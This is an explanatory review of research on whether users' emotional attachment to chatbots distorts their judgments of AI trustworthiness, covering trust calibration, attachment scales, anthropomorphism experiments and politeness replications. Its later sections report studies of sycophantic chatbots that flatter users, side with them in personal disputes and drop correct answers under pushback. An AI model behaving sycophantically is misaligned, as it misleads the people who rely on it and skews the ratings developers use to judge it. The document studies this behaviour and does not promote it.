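# How users' emotional attachment distorts their judgments of an AI's trustworthiness

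## Trust, attachment and what counts as a distorted judgment

People who talk to AI chatbots a great deal, including users of companion apps for friendship or romance, sometimes grow attached to them. They confide in the software, turn to it when they are upset and miss it when it changes. Developers, researchers and journalists ask these people how well the software works, and the answers go into training data, product evaluations and public debate about AI. If fondness leads users to overrate a system, the error ends up there too. Researchers can measure whether this happens and by how much, but first they have to separate the several things people mean by "trusting" a chatbot.

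Lin and Hou (2026), in *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, interviewed seven undergraduates who used ChatGPT at least two or three times a week. One of them valued ChatGPT because it "never makes me feel disappointed." The remark describes how the conversations feel, which the student is best placed to judge. The student did not claim that the chatbot had never misled them, though a listener might hear the remark that way.

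When a user sincerely says that a chatbot "has never steered me wrong", that is good evidence that the user is content, and fair evidence that they remember no serious mistake. How well it supports the claim that the chatbot made none depends on how often users notice its mistakes. A user who is given the wrong opening time for a shop will find out the same afternoon, but one who is given a wrong explanation of why a friend has gone quiet may never find out, particularly if they act on it and the friendship lapses.

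### Trust, reliance and calibration

Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, distinguished trustworthiness, trust and reliance long before chatbots, in work on autopilots and plant controls. Trustworthiness is how reliable, honest and safe a system actually is for a given use. Trust is the user's belief that the system is trustworthy, or their willingness to depend on it. Reliance is acting on the system's output, which an observer can record without asking the user anything. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (2026) separates trust from reliance in much the same way for conversational AI, and uses "over-reliance" only for handing over a task without adequate scrutiny.

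Lee and See (2004) argued in *Trust in Automation* that trust guides reliance when a machine is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for the operator to fully understand what the machine is doing. Anyone using a language model is ordinarily in this position. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), listed workload and risk as other influences on reliance and stressed how much individuals differ. A tired student, for example, may hand in an answer she distrusts. A study that records only trust ratings therefore doesn't show what people did with the advice.

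Misuse is relying on a machine when one should not, and disuse is rejecting a machine that would have helped. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as a case of misuse. It ran aground because its crew did not notice that the automated navigation had malfunctioned. Some paper mill operators fell into disuse when they rejected automated controllers. Trust calibration is how closely a user's trust matches the system's trustworthiness, and it can be poor because the user trusts the system too much or too little. High trust is not a mistake in itself. If a system is nearly always right, an attached user who depends heavily on it is judging it more accurately than a sceptic who dismisses it.

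Psychologists also distinguish cognitive trust, which comes from judging the other party competent, from affective trust, which comes from feeling cared for by them or close to them. Accounts from people who use chatbots for emotional support show the difference. For *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) collected 92 diary entries over two weeks from 24 people who used generative AI this way at least weekly, then interviewed each of them. Trust grew out of familiarity, which came from personalised replies, and out of users' sense that they controlled the conversation, neither of which is the same as a record of correct answers. The same article describes research by Wang and colleagues (2025) on support for social anxiety. People with severe problems came to trust the AI because it seemed empathetic and non-judgmental, while inaccuracy and poor memory limited trust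 among people with milder problems.

Affective trust can be justified. If a person wants a patient listener, a system's patience is a good reason to trust it in that role, but it is not evidence that the system will get a drug dose right. A respondent rating a single survey item such as "I trust this AI" may be judging the system as a listener or as a source of dosing advice, and the researcher cannot tell which from the score.

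### Attachment and the dispute over the word

Most of this research uses "emotional attachment" broadly, to mean a felt bond with an AI system, shown for example by sadness at separation or by turning to it for comfort. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, feelings or a mind to a machine. The two often occur together. In 2026 the biologist Richard Dawkins came to regard Anthropic's chatbot Claude as a friend and also told it that it was conscious, as Gleick recounts unsympathetically in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*. But one can occur without the other. Participants in *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) formed deep attachments while denying that chatbots had "real" human qualities, and the students whom Lin and Hou interviewed told ChatGPT things they kept from their partners while recognising its limits; one called it "still just a machine." So if a human-like face or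 name raises trust in an experiment, we can't conclude anything about attachment from that result alone. Volpato and colleagues describe even the findings on anthropomorphism and trust in generative AI as mixed.

Some psychologists object to the word "attachment" itself. In the tradition John Bowlby founded with his work on infants and caregivers, attachment means more than liking or frequent use. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) lists four functions of a true attachment bond: the person wants to stay close to the figure, treats it as a safe haven in distress, uses it as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when separated from it. In a critical review for *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo compared 12 original studies of robots and chatbots against this standard. They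 concluded that people form personally meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies do not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

The studies may fall short because researchers looked for the four functions and did not find them, or because few researchers looked. Dolan also cites a 2025 review of 30 human-robot studies that criticizes research on emotional bonds with robots for seldom drawing on attachment theory. This suggests that lack of testing explains a good part of the shortfall. The Impram and Szabo review is also small and describes itself as not exhaustive. Two of its 12 studies were preprints, and the detailed logs of the original literature search had not survived, so the team had to verify each included source afterwards.

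Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School argues instead that AI companions are "hyper attachment objects", because they combine instant access and steady affirmation with little risk of rejection. A summary from Harvard reports that users of the companion app Replika rated their companion as closer to them than any human relationship except a family member, whereas users of a general-purpose assistant rated it below their human relationships. But closeness is only part of what the four functions require. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) takes an intermediate position, describing a one-way bond that people form through direct interaction, with some features of attachment to objects and pets as well as to people. The article cites users who grieved when Replika was unavailable.

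This argument matters little for the accuracy of ratings, because a bond can fail the secure-base test and still lead someone to rate an AI generously. Two studies of "attached users" may have identified rather different people because their questionnaires differ. *Attachment to Artificial Intelligence* (Kasturiratna and Hartanto, 2026) presents a 15-item scale developed over five studies with 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States. The items cover emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and what the editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes as respectful or moral consideration for the AI. High scorers tended to be lonelier and more socially anxious, but they also reported more positive wellbeing.

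Another instrument, the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale, measures a person's style of relating more than the strength of the bond. It scores attachment anxiety (roughly, needing reassurance from the AI) and attachment avoidance (discomfort with closeness to it). The main study had 265 participants, according to Cosmos' *Is your chatbot your friend?*, and Neuroscience News noted that the results do not show people forming genuine emotional attachments to AI. Other researchers ask how strong the bond feels. One such survey, described in PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*, measured anthropomorphism in a separate questionnaire, with items like "I think AI is alive." The UK trials of a relationship-seeking chatbot used their own attachment measures. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found that some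 scales of "AI dependence" risk mixing emotional with functional dependence, and that others ask about emotional attachment without measuring dependence at all.

Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported, in ratings, surveys, reviews or posts, and self-reports can be very inaccurate. Lin and Hou cite a finding that 92.9% of students behaved towards a chatbot in companionship-like ways in their conversation logs, while 11.8% said that they used AI for companionship. Also, when the same person fills in an attachment scale and a trust scale in one sitting, a good mood or a habit of agreeing with statements raises both scores, so the two will correlate even if neither influences the other.

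### Judgment error and sensitivity

Researchers have often raised the concern, without testing it, that attachment could lead users to trust a system too much. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, a field study with older adults, two participants became and remained highly attached to a robot, and the researchers noted that they might be at risk of over-trusting it. The concern is reasonable, but attachment scores do not measure over-trust, which requires comparing users' beliefs about the system with its actual performance.

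Judgment error and sensitivity measure how distorted a user's judgment is. Judgment error is the reliability the user reports minus the system's independently measured reliability. Sensitivity is how much the user's reported trust changes when the system's reliability changes. If both are percentages, sensitivity is the change in reported trust divided by the change in measured reliability.

Suppose a chatbot gives the right answer to 90% of questions about cooking and 50% of questions about tenancy law. Two users estimate its reliability on each topic. User B is attached to the chatbot and user A is not.

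| | Cooking | Tenancy law | Mean error | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured reliability (%) | 90 | 50 | | |
| User A's estimate | 88 | 56 | +2 | 0.8 |
| User B's estimate | 92 | 84 | +18 | 0.2 |

User A is 2 points too low on cooking and 6 too high on law, for a mean error of +2. User B is 2 points too high on cooking and 34 too high on law, for a mean of +18. The true values lie 40 points apart. A's estimates lie 32 points apart, which gives a sensitivity of 32/40, or 0.8, and B's lie 8 apart, which gives 8/40, or 0.2. One can also write each user's estimates as a straight line:

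- User A: estimate = 16 + 0.8 × true reliability
- User B: estimate = 74 + 0.2 × true reliability

B begins from 74 whatever the chatbot does, and its performance moves the estimate only a little from there. (Two topics always fit a line perfectly. A real study would need more levels of reliability, and repeated estimates, to know whether the line means anything.)

On cooking alone, B's judgment looks as accurate as A's, since both are off by 2 points. A study that tests attached users only on topics where the system performs well will therefore find almost no distortion. The distortion appears on the weak topic, where it also affects behaviour. If both users act on an answer whenever they believe the chatbot is more than 80% reliable on the topic, A will act on its cooking answers but look elsewhere for tenancy law. B will act on its answers to both, and half of the legal answers will be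 wrong.

The mean error doesn't show whether a user knows where the chatbot fails, so the sensitivity is needed too. A third user who answers 70 for both topics has a mean error of zero, because an underestimate of 20 points cancels an overestimate of 20, but doesn't know which topic the chatbot is worse at. Someone who answers 100 and 60 overrates the chatbot by 10 points on both topics, but has a sensitivity of 1 and knows which topic needs more care. Lee and See drew a related distinction between calibration and what they called resolution, which is how finely a person's trust discriminates between levels of capability.

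Many surveys ask people to rate their agreement with a statement, say from one to seven, rather than give a percentage. A six out of seven is neither right nor wrong about a system that succeeds 70% of the time, so researchers can't calculate a judgment error from such ratings. They can still measure sensitivity, in scale points, by varying the system's reliability and checking whether the ratings change with it.

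### Three rival explanations for the link

The table does not show that attachment caused B's error. A and B may differ in what they know about law, or in how readily they trust anyone. The effect of attachment is the difference between the error B makes and the error B would have made without the bond, given the same answers. Nobody can observe the second error, so researchers compare groups of people. When attached users in such a comparison report more trust, there are at least three possible explanations other than distortion.

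The system may actually serve attached users better. They tend to tell it more about themselves, which may make its replies more useful, and they may also ask it different questions. If B asks mostly simple questions about tenancy and the chatbot gets 84% of those right, then B's estimate is exact, and the researcher was wrong to apply the general figure of 50% to B. Judgments about comfort are even harder to call distorted. Dolan mentions a survey of students using Replika in which 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. If the question is whether they felt supported, there is little room for their answers to be wrong.

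To rule this out, researchers must either have the answers each user received scored by people who do not know which users are attached, or give every user the same tasks with the AI's accuracy known and held constant. Advice about a friendship has no answer key, so researchers must choose an outcome in advance, such as loneliness some weeks later, and accept that it captures only part of what good advice would achieve.

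A good experience with an AI may come first and produce the attachment. In the model in *Human-AI attachment*, a person expects the AI to meet some need, feels good when it does, and only then forms a lasting bond. *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism on university students' use* argues for the reverse order, in which human-like dialogue creates a bond before the user has thought much about reliability, and the bond then raises cognitive trust. The results of a one-time survey fit both accounts equally well.

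If experience came first, B's estimate may still be wrong, but because of luck rather than attachment. With a chatbot that is right half the time, about one user in 18 will see at least eight correct answers in the first ten by chance. Those users will overrate it and have good reason to grow fond of it, so their attachment would accompany the error without having caused it.

Measuring trust and attachment repeatedly helps to show which changed first, although something else could still drive both. Random assignment gives stronger evidence. Researchers vary something that changes attachment, hold the system's accuracy constant, check that attachment did change, and then measure judgment error. But they can usually assign only a warmer tone or a more human persona, and warmth may raise trust within minutes, before any bond exists. To attribute the error to attachment, they need further evidence,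 for instance that the error grows over weeks along with the bond while the tone stays the same.

The remaining possibility is that disappointed users left. Suppose 100 people start using a system that is right 70% of the time. By luck, half get mostly good answers and rate it 90, while the other half get mostly bad ones and rate it 50. Six months later, the disappointed half has left and the 50 who stayed have grown attached. A researcher surveys those 50 along with 100 newcomers, whose ratings average 70, like those of the original 100. The attached users rate the system 20 points higher than the newcomers, even though no one's rating has changed.

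Research on companion apps can miss people who lost trust and left if it recruits only current users. In a Norwegian study that followed 25 Replika users, listed in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, updates and technical glitches destroyed people's trust and led them to abandon the relationship. A survey of 123 Replika users, which *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites, recruited from social media groups for companion chatbots, where satisfied users are likely to gather. App reviews are also a selective sample. Silicon Canals points out that the 1,854 Replika reviews in one analysis came from people with a motive to write one. Departures can also hide a real effect of attachment on trust. If attachment keeps some disappointed users from leaving, their low trust ratings will pull down the average among long-term users.

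Researchers can address this problem by recruiting people before they first use the system and continuing to survey all of them, including those who quit. In a randomised trial, they also have to analyse everyone as part of the group they were originally assigned to, whether or not they kept using the system. Users who deleted the app early are tedious to track down and have little reason to answer, but without their ratings researchers can't tell whether attachment changed users' judgments or the more critical users left.

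## Laboratory advisers that look human and grow less reliable

To measure how far people misjudge an adviser, researchers need to know how reliable it really is. The simplest way is to build the adviser and set its error rate in advance. Psychologists were doing this before there were language models to test. They delivered advice through a plain computer, an animated face or a person, made the advice less reliable as the session went on, and recorded how quickly people stopped trusting it.

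In *Almost human* (2016), de Visser, Monfort and colleagues used three such experiments to address a disagreement among researchers about whether people apply the same social rules to computers as to each other or respond to machines differently. They thought the degree of human likeness might explain why there was evidence for both views. Their participants took advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually got worse.

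Trust in the more human-like advisers was more resistant to breakdown, which the team called trust resilience. The difference between advisers grew when participants faced more uncertainty. It largely disappeared when the advisers tried to repair trust as people do, such as by apologising.

### What a slower decline in trust means

The advice in these experiments really was getting worse, so people whose trust held up were less sensitive to the change. Such resilience would be good if a reliable adviser had just had an unlucky run.

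Low sensitivity to an adviser's decline can mean that people trusted it too much at the end or too little at the start. Suppose an adviser goes from always right to always wrong, and people's trust in a plain computer falls from 100 to 20. If trust in an avatar falls from 100 to 60, people badly overrate the avatar by the end. If it falls from 60 to 20, they end up as wary of the avatar as of the computer, but they underrated it while it was still good. Both cases would count as resilience, because trust in the avatar falls by only 40 points, compared with 80 for the computer.

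The usual explanation is that people expect and forgive mistakes from other people but expect machines to be consistent. *Brains or Beauty*, a paper on trust in software agents, cites separate evidence of "algorithm aversion" from Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people tolerated an algorithm's error less than a human's.

Forgiving an adviser's errors is clearly a distortion, but expecting them may not be. If a participant believes that a machine is right 99% of the time, one wrong answer suggests that something has broken. If she believes that a person is right 80% of the time, she expects one wrong answer in five, so a single error gives her little reason to change her mind. She may therefore reasonably lose trust in the machine faster at first. But an adviser who is right 80% of the time would get ten independent questions in a row wrong only about once in ten million attempts.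 If she still trusts the human-like adviser after ten straight errors, she is making allowances that its record doesn't support.

The finding about uncertainty fits either account. Participants can judge the adviser by its answers when they can see that one is wrong, but otherwise they rely on their existing assumptions about that kind of adviser, which a face or a voice can influence. People who confide in a chatbot often ask about matters where mistakes are hard to spot, so any effect of human likeness could be larger in those conversations than on a quiz.

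The trust repair result suggests that a human face isn't essential, since behaviour could largely make up the difference between advisers. But an apology alone doesn't make the next answer more accurate. A decade later, it was still an open question whether trust repair works for robots. Ayaz and de Visser (2026), writing about a brain study of young men's reactions to a robot's mistakes, wanted to test acknowledging the error, apologising and signalling good intent.

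### Attempts to find the effect again

Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, replicated the 2016 design with a vocabulary task. Sixty participants guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, they guessed alone, saw an agent's recommendation, rated how much they trusted it, and made a final choice. Each trial therefore produced a trust rating and showed whether the participant switched to the agent's answer.

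Every participant worked with four agents: a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The agents' reliability dropped from 100% to 67.5%, then 50%, then 0%. Some participants watched an introductory video about the agents, and others did not. Trust declined differently across the agents, but Hapsari and colleagues found little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient.

This casts fairly serious doubt on the original finding but doesn't refute it. If the researchers divided the words evenly, each participant saw only six words for each agent at each level of reliability, which is little data for estimating how fast trust falls. Participants also met all four agents, so they could compare them directly, and someone who has just caught the robot giving bad advice may become suspicious of the human too.

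*Advice Taking from Humans and Machines*, an older brain-imaging study, found evidence against the idea that people forgive humans more readily than machines. Some participants received advice from a human, some from a machine and some from nobody. By the second run, participants used bad advice from the human less than bad advice from the machine. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because the two advice groups had only 24 people in total and the result rests on a three-way interaction that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.035). Participants who received no advice performed better than both advice groups.

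*Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) found that appearance made no detectable difference. Ninety-eight students looked through a simulated submarine periscope and classified 96 ships with help from a system called SAM. SAM was always right in clear conditions, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog, which made it right about half the time overall. Some students saw SAM as the face of a humanoid robot, and others saw it as a camera lens.

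The students saw the robot face as more human-like, but it had no apparent effect on how much they said they trusted SAM, how accurately they used its advice or how confident they were when they accepted it. In one condition, SAM's voice rose, as if asking a question, on whichever part of the answer was wrong. Students who heard this did better on all three measures than students who heard a monotone or the same inflections placed at random. The random inflections sounded just as human, so the benefit came from marking the wrong part of the answer.

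However, the experiment compared two fairly human systems, because even the camera-lens version had a man's name and a recorded human voice. Changes to an agent can also be too slight to make it seem more human, as Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley report in *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*. In that case, we can learn little about what human likeness does from finding no effect on trust.

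### Reported trust and trusting behaviour

Some experiments find that human likeness raises trust, but mainly when researchers ask people how much they trust the agent. Kulms and Kopp (2019), in *More human-likeness, more trust?*, compared a computer, a virtual character and a human as partners in a cooperative game. Kulms had developed such games for a dissertation, *Trust in interdependent and task-oriented human-computer cooperation* (2018). The player and the agent must both contribute to solve a two-dimensional puzzle resembling Tetris, and the player can take or ignore the agent's advice.

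Participants reported more trust in the more human-like partners on questionnaires, but in the game logs they were no more likely to take those partners' advice. Only the quality of the advice affected whether they took it. A researcher with just one of these measures would have missed the difference between the trust people reported and how they acted.

Carter and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reviewed earlier work. In one investment game, participants preferred partners with more realistic faces but did not entrust more money to them. The review describes the effects of human likeness as inconsistent, often small and usually limited to what people report. However, it also summarises a meta-analysis in which some effects extended to behaviour. Yee and colleagues analysed 25 studies published between 1996 and 2005 and found that adding a human-like face had a small effect on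 both reported trust and behaviour, accounting for about 2% of the variation in each. Making the face more realistic had an even smaller effect on reports and none on behaviour.

Behaviour does seem to change in some newer experiments. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants identified threats in a simulation and often deferred to a robot whose advice was random. Human-like social interaction modestly raised their trust. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* reports another positive result, from 31 people, and its title suggests that an agent's status matters as well as its human likeness. These results make it hard to claim that human likeness never affects behaviour, but the effects are modest or come from small samples.

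Participants' reports and behaviour could differ for several reasons. A person who says she trusts a partner may mean that she likes it, which is affective trust, while her choice in a game depends on whether she thinks a particular move is good. Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, a concern that Yee and colleagues raised about this literature. Or the behavioural measure may be too insensitive. If good and bad advice are easy to tell apart, nearly everyone will take the good advice and reject the bad, whoever offers it, and a real difference in trust will not show in their choices.

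The split between reported trust and behaviour is mildly reassuring for someone worried about users acting on bad advice. It is less reassuring for anyone who surveys users, because surveys measure reported trust. If a friendlier face raises the score without changing how much users rely on the advice, a company may believe it has built a more dependable product when the advice is no better.

Human likeness also seems to change which qualities make people trust a chatbot. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which warmth raised trust in human-like chatbots more than competence did, while competence mattered more for machine-like ones. A single trust score could therefore reflect different qualities in two products that differ only in presentation.

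### Politeness towards the computer that asks

People can also give a wrong rating out of politeness, even when they haven't misjudged what they are rating. Many diners will tell a waiter the meal was fine and then complain about it on the way home. In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues tested whether people are also polite to computers, in an experiment that Nass, Moon and Carney described at length in 1999.

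Heyselaar (2023) repeated the procedure almost step by step in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. A computer presents 20 facts about American culture, supposedly chosen to suit what the participant already knows, and then gives a 12-question multiple-choice test. It tells every participant that they got the same eight questions right, and it praises its own teaching. The participant then rates the session on 21 adjectives, including "competent", "helpful", "accurate" and "warm". Some answer on the computer that taught them, and others on an identical machine in the next room.

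Everyone received the same facts and feedback, so the tutor's performance cannot explain any difference between the groups. In the original experiment, with ten Stanford undergraduates in each group, those who answered on the same computer rated it 5.6 on average on the combined index, while those who had changed rooms rated it 4.5. The same-computer group's answers were also more uniform, which Nass and colleagues took as a sign of less honesty. The computer had no face or voice and never called itself "I".

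Heyselaar ran the two conditions with 132 participants in the Netherlands and found the same average, 5.7, in both. The original gap was about one and a half standard deviations. A sample of this size would almost certainly have revealed an effect close to that size, but it could have missed one of about a third of a standard deviation.

Heyselaar favors novelty as the explanation. In the early 1990s, people who used computers daily mostly wrote e-mails and documents, so a machine that taught and praised them was strange in a way that a desktop computer no longer is. Heyselaar also suggests that participants may now assume all computers are connected. If they thought the tutor could see what they typed in the other room, they may have been polite in both rooms.

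*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that people should still respond socially to chatbots, because chatbots are new and give off richer social cues than desktop computers did. The failed replication is a reason to test this prediction before relying on it. Chugunova and Sele (2020) reviewed more than 110 experiments and concluded that people respond less emotionally and socially to automated agents than to humans. Their review predates current chatbots, and a weaker social response could still be strong enough to raise a rating.

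The closest modern match to the 1990s experiment is a chatbot that itself asks, "Did that help?" A thumbs-up button under a reply is a looser match, because the company provides the button and the chatbot has not asked for anything. A survey sent by an independent researcher resembles the computer in the next room, provided that users believe the chatbot will not see their answers. Researchers can't subtract the original 1.1-point gap from today's ratings, but they can still use the design as a check. If users give lower ratings when somebody else asks, at least part of the excess was politeness that hid a lower opinion. If their ratings stay high whoever asks, they may sincerely, and perhaps wrongly, believe that the chatbot is that good.

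### Short sessions and lasting bonds

The researchers did not measure attachment in any of the trust-resilience or cooperative-game experiments. They varied how an adviser looked or behaved in sessions of perhaps an hour, and participants had no reason to miss the adviser afterwards.

The effects of human likeness and attachment may also move in opposite directions over time. Carter and colleagues predict that any extra trust in a human-like machine will fade as people learn what it can do. They cite a study in which novices trusted robots with human-like head movements more, but only until they understood the robots better. Heyselaar describes a three-week study in which people chatted with a chatbot meant to be a friend and rated it less intimate, believable and likable with each conversation. Any distortion from attachment should grow over the same weeks in which the novelty of a human-like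 machine wears off, so a one-hour experiment is too short to detect it.

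## Agreeable chatbots: more approval, less accuracy

The advisers in those experiments differed in how they looked or sounded, but chatbots also differ in how readily they take the user's side. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. It is a particular problem for anyone who relies on users' ratings, because users can like an answer more when the model gives in to them, even if that makes the answer worse.

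*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. The paper's own experiments compare how much people approve of a chatbot after a conversation with how well it stands up to pressure.

### One model with four personas

Naveed and Fain created four personas from one model, GPT-5.4-mini, by changing its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that users normally don't see. The objective prompt told the model to judge claims on their merits, hold its position unless the user gave it a real reason to change, and stay respectful. The soft-sycophantic prompt told it to agree first and raise any concerns gently. The hard-sycophantic prompt told it never to say that the user was wrong. The baseline had no persona prompt and shows how the model ordinarily behaves.

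The researchers first ran the personas through published tests, without human participants. One was MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge exam in which nobody argues with the model. Another was TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. In the version they used, a user kept challenging the model's answer and defending a wrong one. A third test presented the same quarrel twice, once from each side, and counted how often the model told both people they were not at fault.

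| Persona | Correct without pressure (%) | Correct after pressure (%) | Cleared both sides of a quarrel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0 | 81.9 | 19.4 |
| Baseline | 54.3 | 59.6 | 24.6 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6 | 44.7 | 40.7 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6 | 8.7 | 62.7 |

The two accuracy columns use different questions, so personas can only be compared within a column. Their accuracy was similar when the user didn't argue but differed greatly when the user did. The gap also depends on how hard the user pushes. In a milder test, where the user only questions an answer, the objective persona switched to a wrong answer 4.2% of the time and the hard-sycophantic persona 15.4%.

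Two hundred people then discussed three policy proposals (stricter moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics) with one of the personas. After each discussion, they rated their agreement with the statement "I trusted the information and reasoning provided by the LLM" from one to five. The objective persona averaged 3.73 and the baseline 4.26. People also rated the objective persona as less respectful and less satisfying than each of the other three.

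Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly above the baseline on trust, respect or satisfaction, and the baseline had the highest average trust of the four. Naveed and Fain think the baseline model may already be so agreeable that extra flattery makes little difference. On three sets of opinion questions, it sided with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. But with only about 50 people per persona, the study could easily have missed a small difference.

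Another 198 people wrote two emails, one about a wrong pair of headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them using a persona's feedback. A separate model graded the drafts with no information about which persona had helped. People added about 15 words with the objective persona and 7 with the soft-sycophantic one, but the final emails did not differ detectably in quality across personas. The emails may have been too easy for the feedback to matter much. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the version people like better always leaves them worse off.

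We can't calculate a judgment error from the trust ratings because they come from a different task than the accuracy figures, and that task, about a four-day week, has no correct answer. A participant who never disputed a fact with the chatbot also couldn't see how it would respond if she did, and her rating may have been fair for the conversation she had. Still, a company that used trust ratings to choose between versions would pick the baseline over the objective persona and lose 22 percentage points of accuracy on questions like those in the accuracy test when users argue for a falsehood. OpenAI faced a related problem with the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

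It is also unclear whether people rated the objective persona lower because it disagreed with them. It was instructed to skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers short, while the sycophantic personas were instructed to be warm. The personas therefore differed in manner as well as agreement, and people may have disliked only the bluntness.

### Flattery about people's own quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) separately varied whether an AI agreed with people and how warmly it wrote. They took four disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In all four, the forum's readers had judged that the writer was in the wrong. In the first experiment, 804 participants imagined being the writer and read an AI reply that either defended or criticised what they had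 done, in either a warm, chatty style or a neutral, machine-like one.

Participants rated the flattering replies higher, even though those replies contradicted the crowd's verdict. The warm style had no significant effect of its own on any rating. This makes it more likely that people in studies like Naveed and Fain's respond to agreement itself as well as to a pleasant manner.

In a later experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives, rather than an imagined one, with a flattering or critical chatbot for eight rounds. Across the experiments, flattery raised rated quality by about 9% to 15%. In the first experiment and the live chats, it also raised performance trust (belief in the AI's capability) by 6% to 8% and moral trust (belief in its integrity) by 6% to 9%. People said they were about 13% more likely to come back with similar questions.

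Participants could hardly have known the answers to some of the trust items. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the same work, list the four parts of the performance score: dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous. Someone who has read a single reply has no evidence that the AI is consistent. Yet the performance score rose when the AI took the reader's side in that reply, which suggests that people's approval of the verdict influenced their judgment of the system.

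In the preprint's live chats, the researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. This fixed the verdict before the chat began, so neither version could be trusted to judge the conflict. Participants still described the flattering version as "objective" or "fair", and they mentioned objectivity about as often with each version.

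This design probably exaggerates the appeal of flattery. The critical version condemned everyone, even people who had behaved well, so part of the gap may come from people giving an unfair critic lower ratings. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval. The Reddit verdicts are also a crowd's opinion, a weaker standard than the answer to a factual question.

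In a further experiment, 801 people read the replies from the imagined conflicts. Those who believed a person had written the replies trusted them more than those who believed an AI had. But the supposed author made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. As in Kulms and Kopp's game, reported trust was a poor guide to how much the advice influenced people, so an AI's flattery may still influence users who say they don't trust it much.

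### Feeling understood and getting useful advice

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared a neutral chatbot with a sycophantic one and, in some experiments, with a challenging one that questioned the user's views. To make the neutral replies, they generated ordinary replies with GPT-4o and then removed any validating language in a second pass. All three chatbots had the same instructions on tone.

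In one experiment, 500 people talked briefly to all three chatbots about a personal situation and chose the one they would most want to keep talking to. The chatbots were unlabeled and came in random order. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of people, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

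Another experiment, with 391 people, produced a similar split. Participants rated the sycophantic chatbot higher than the neutral one by about half a standard deviation for emotional support, and by nearly three-quarters for recognising their strengths and validating them. Ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly. Participants could apparently tell comfort from information when they rated each one.

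The longest experiment followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned to a chatbot had 12 conversations with it, and a control group had none. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. At the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than that of people with the neutral chatbot, a modest effect.

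Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that feeling understood accounts for 59% of this effect and finding the conversations helpful for 48%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the two overlap. The evidence for these shares is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but could not randomly assign how people felt about them.

People may have liked the sycophantic chatbot for more than how understanding it was. In the three-week results, they also rated its conversations as more helpful than those with the other chatbots and reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. "Helpful" could mean that a conversation was comforting or that its advice was good. An analysis found that the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of other people than the other chatbots' advice.

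Feeling understood was the only session rating that rose over the three weeks, and it rose more steeply with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. If feeling more understood made people overrate the chatbot's usefulness, we might expect rated helpfulness to rise too, but it didn't. This is some evidence against such an effect, though not strong evidence, because the increase in feeling understood was small. The chatbot also kept no memory of earlier conversations, which may have limited any bond.

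### When training for warmth lowers accuracy

Developers can make a model less accurate by training it only to be warm, without asking it to flatter anyone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations with a chatbot and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five finished models, training them further on the rewritten replies. Finally, they compared the warm models with the originals on questions with known answers about general facts, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

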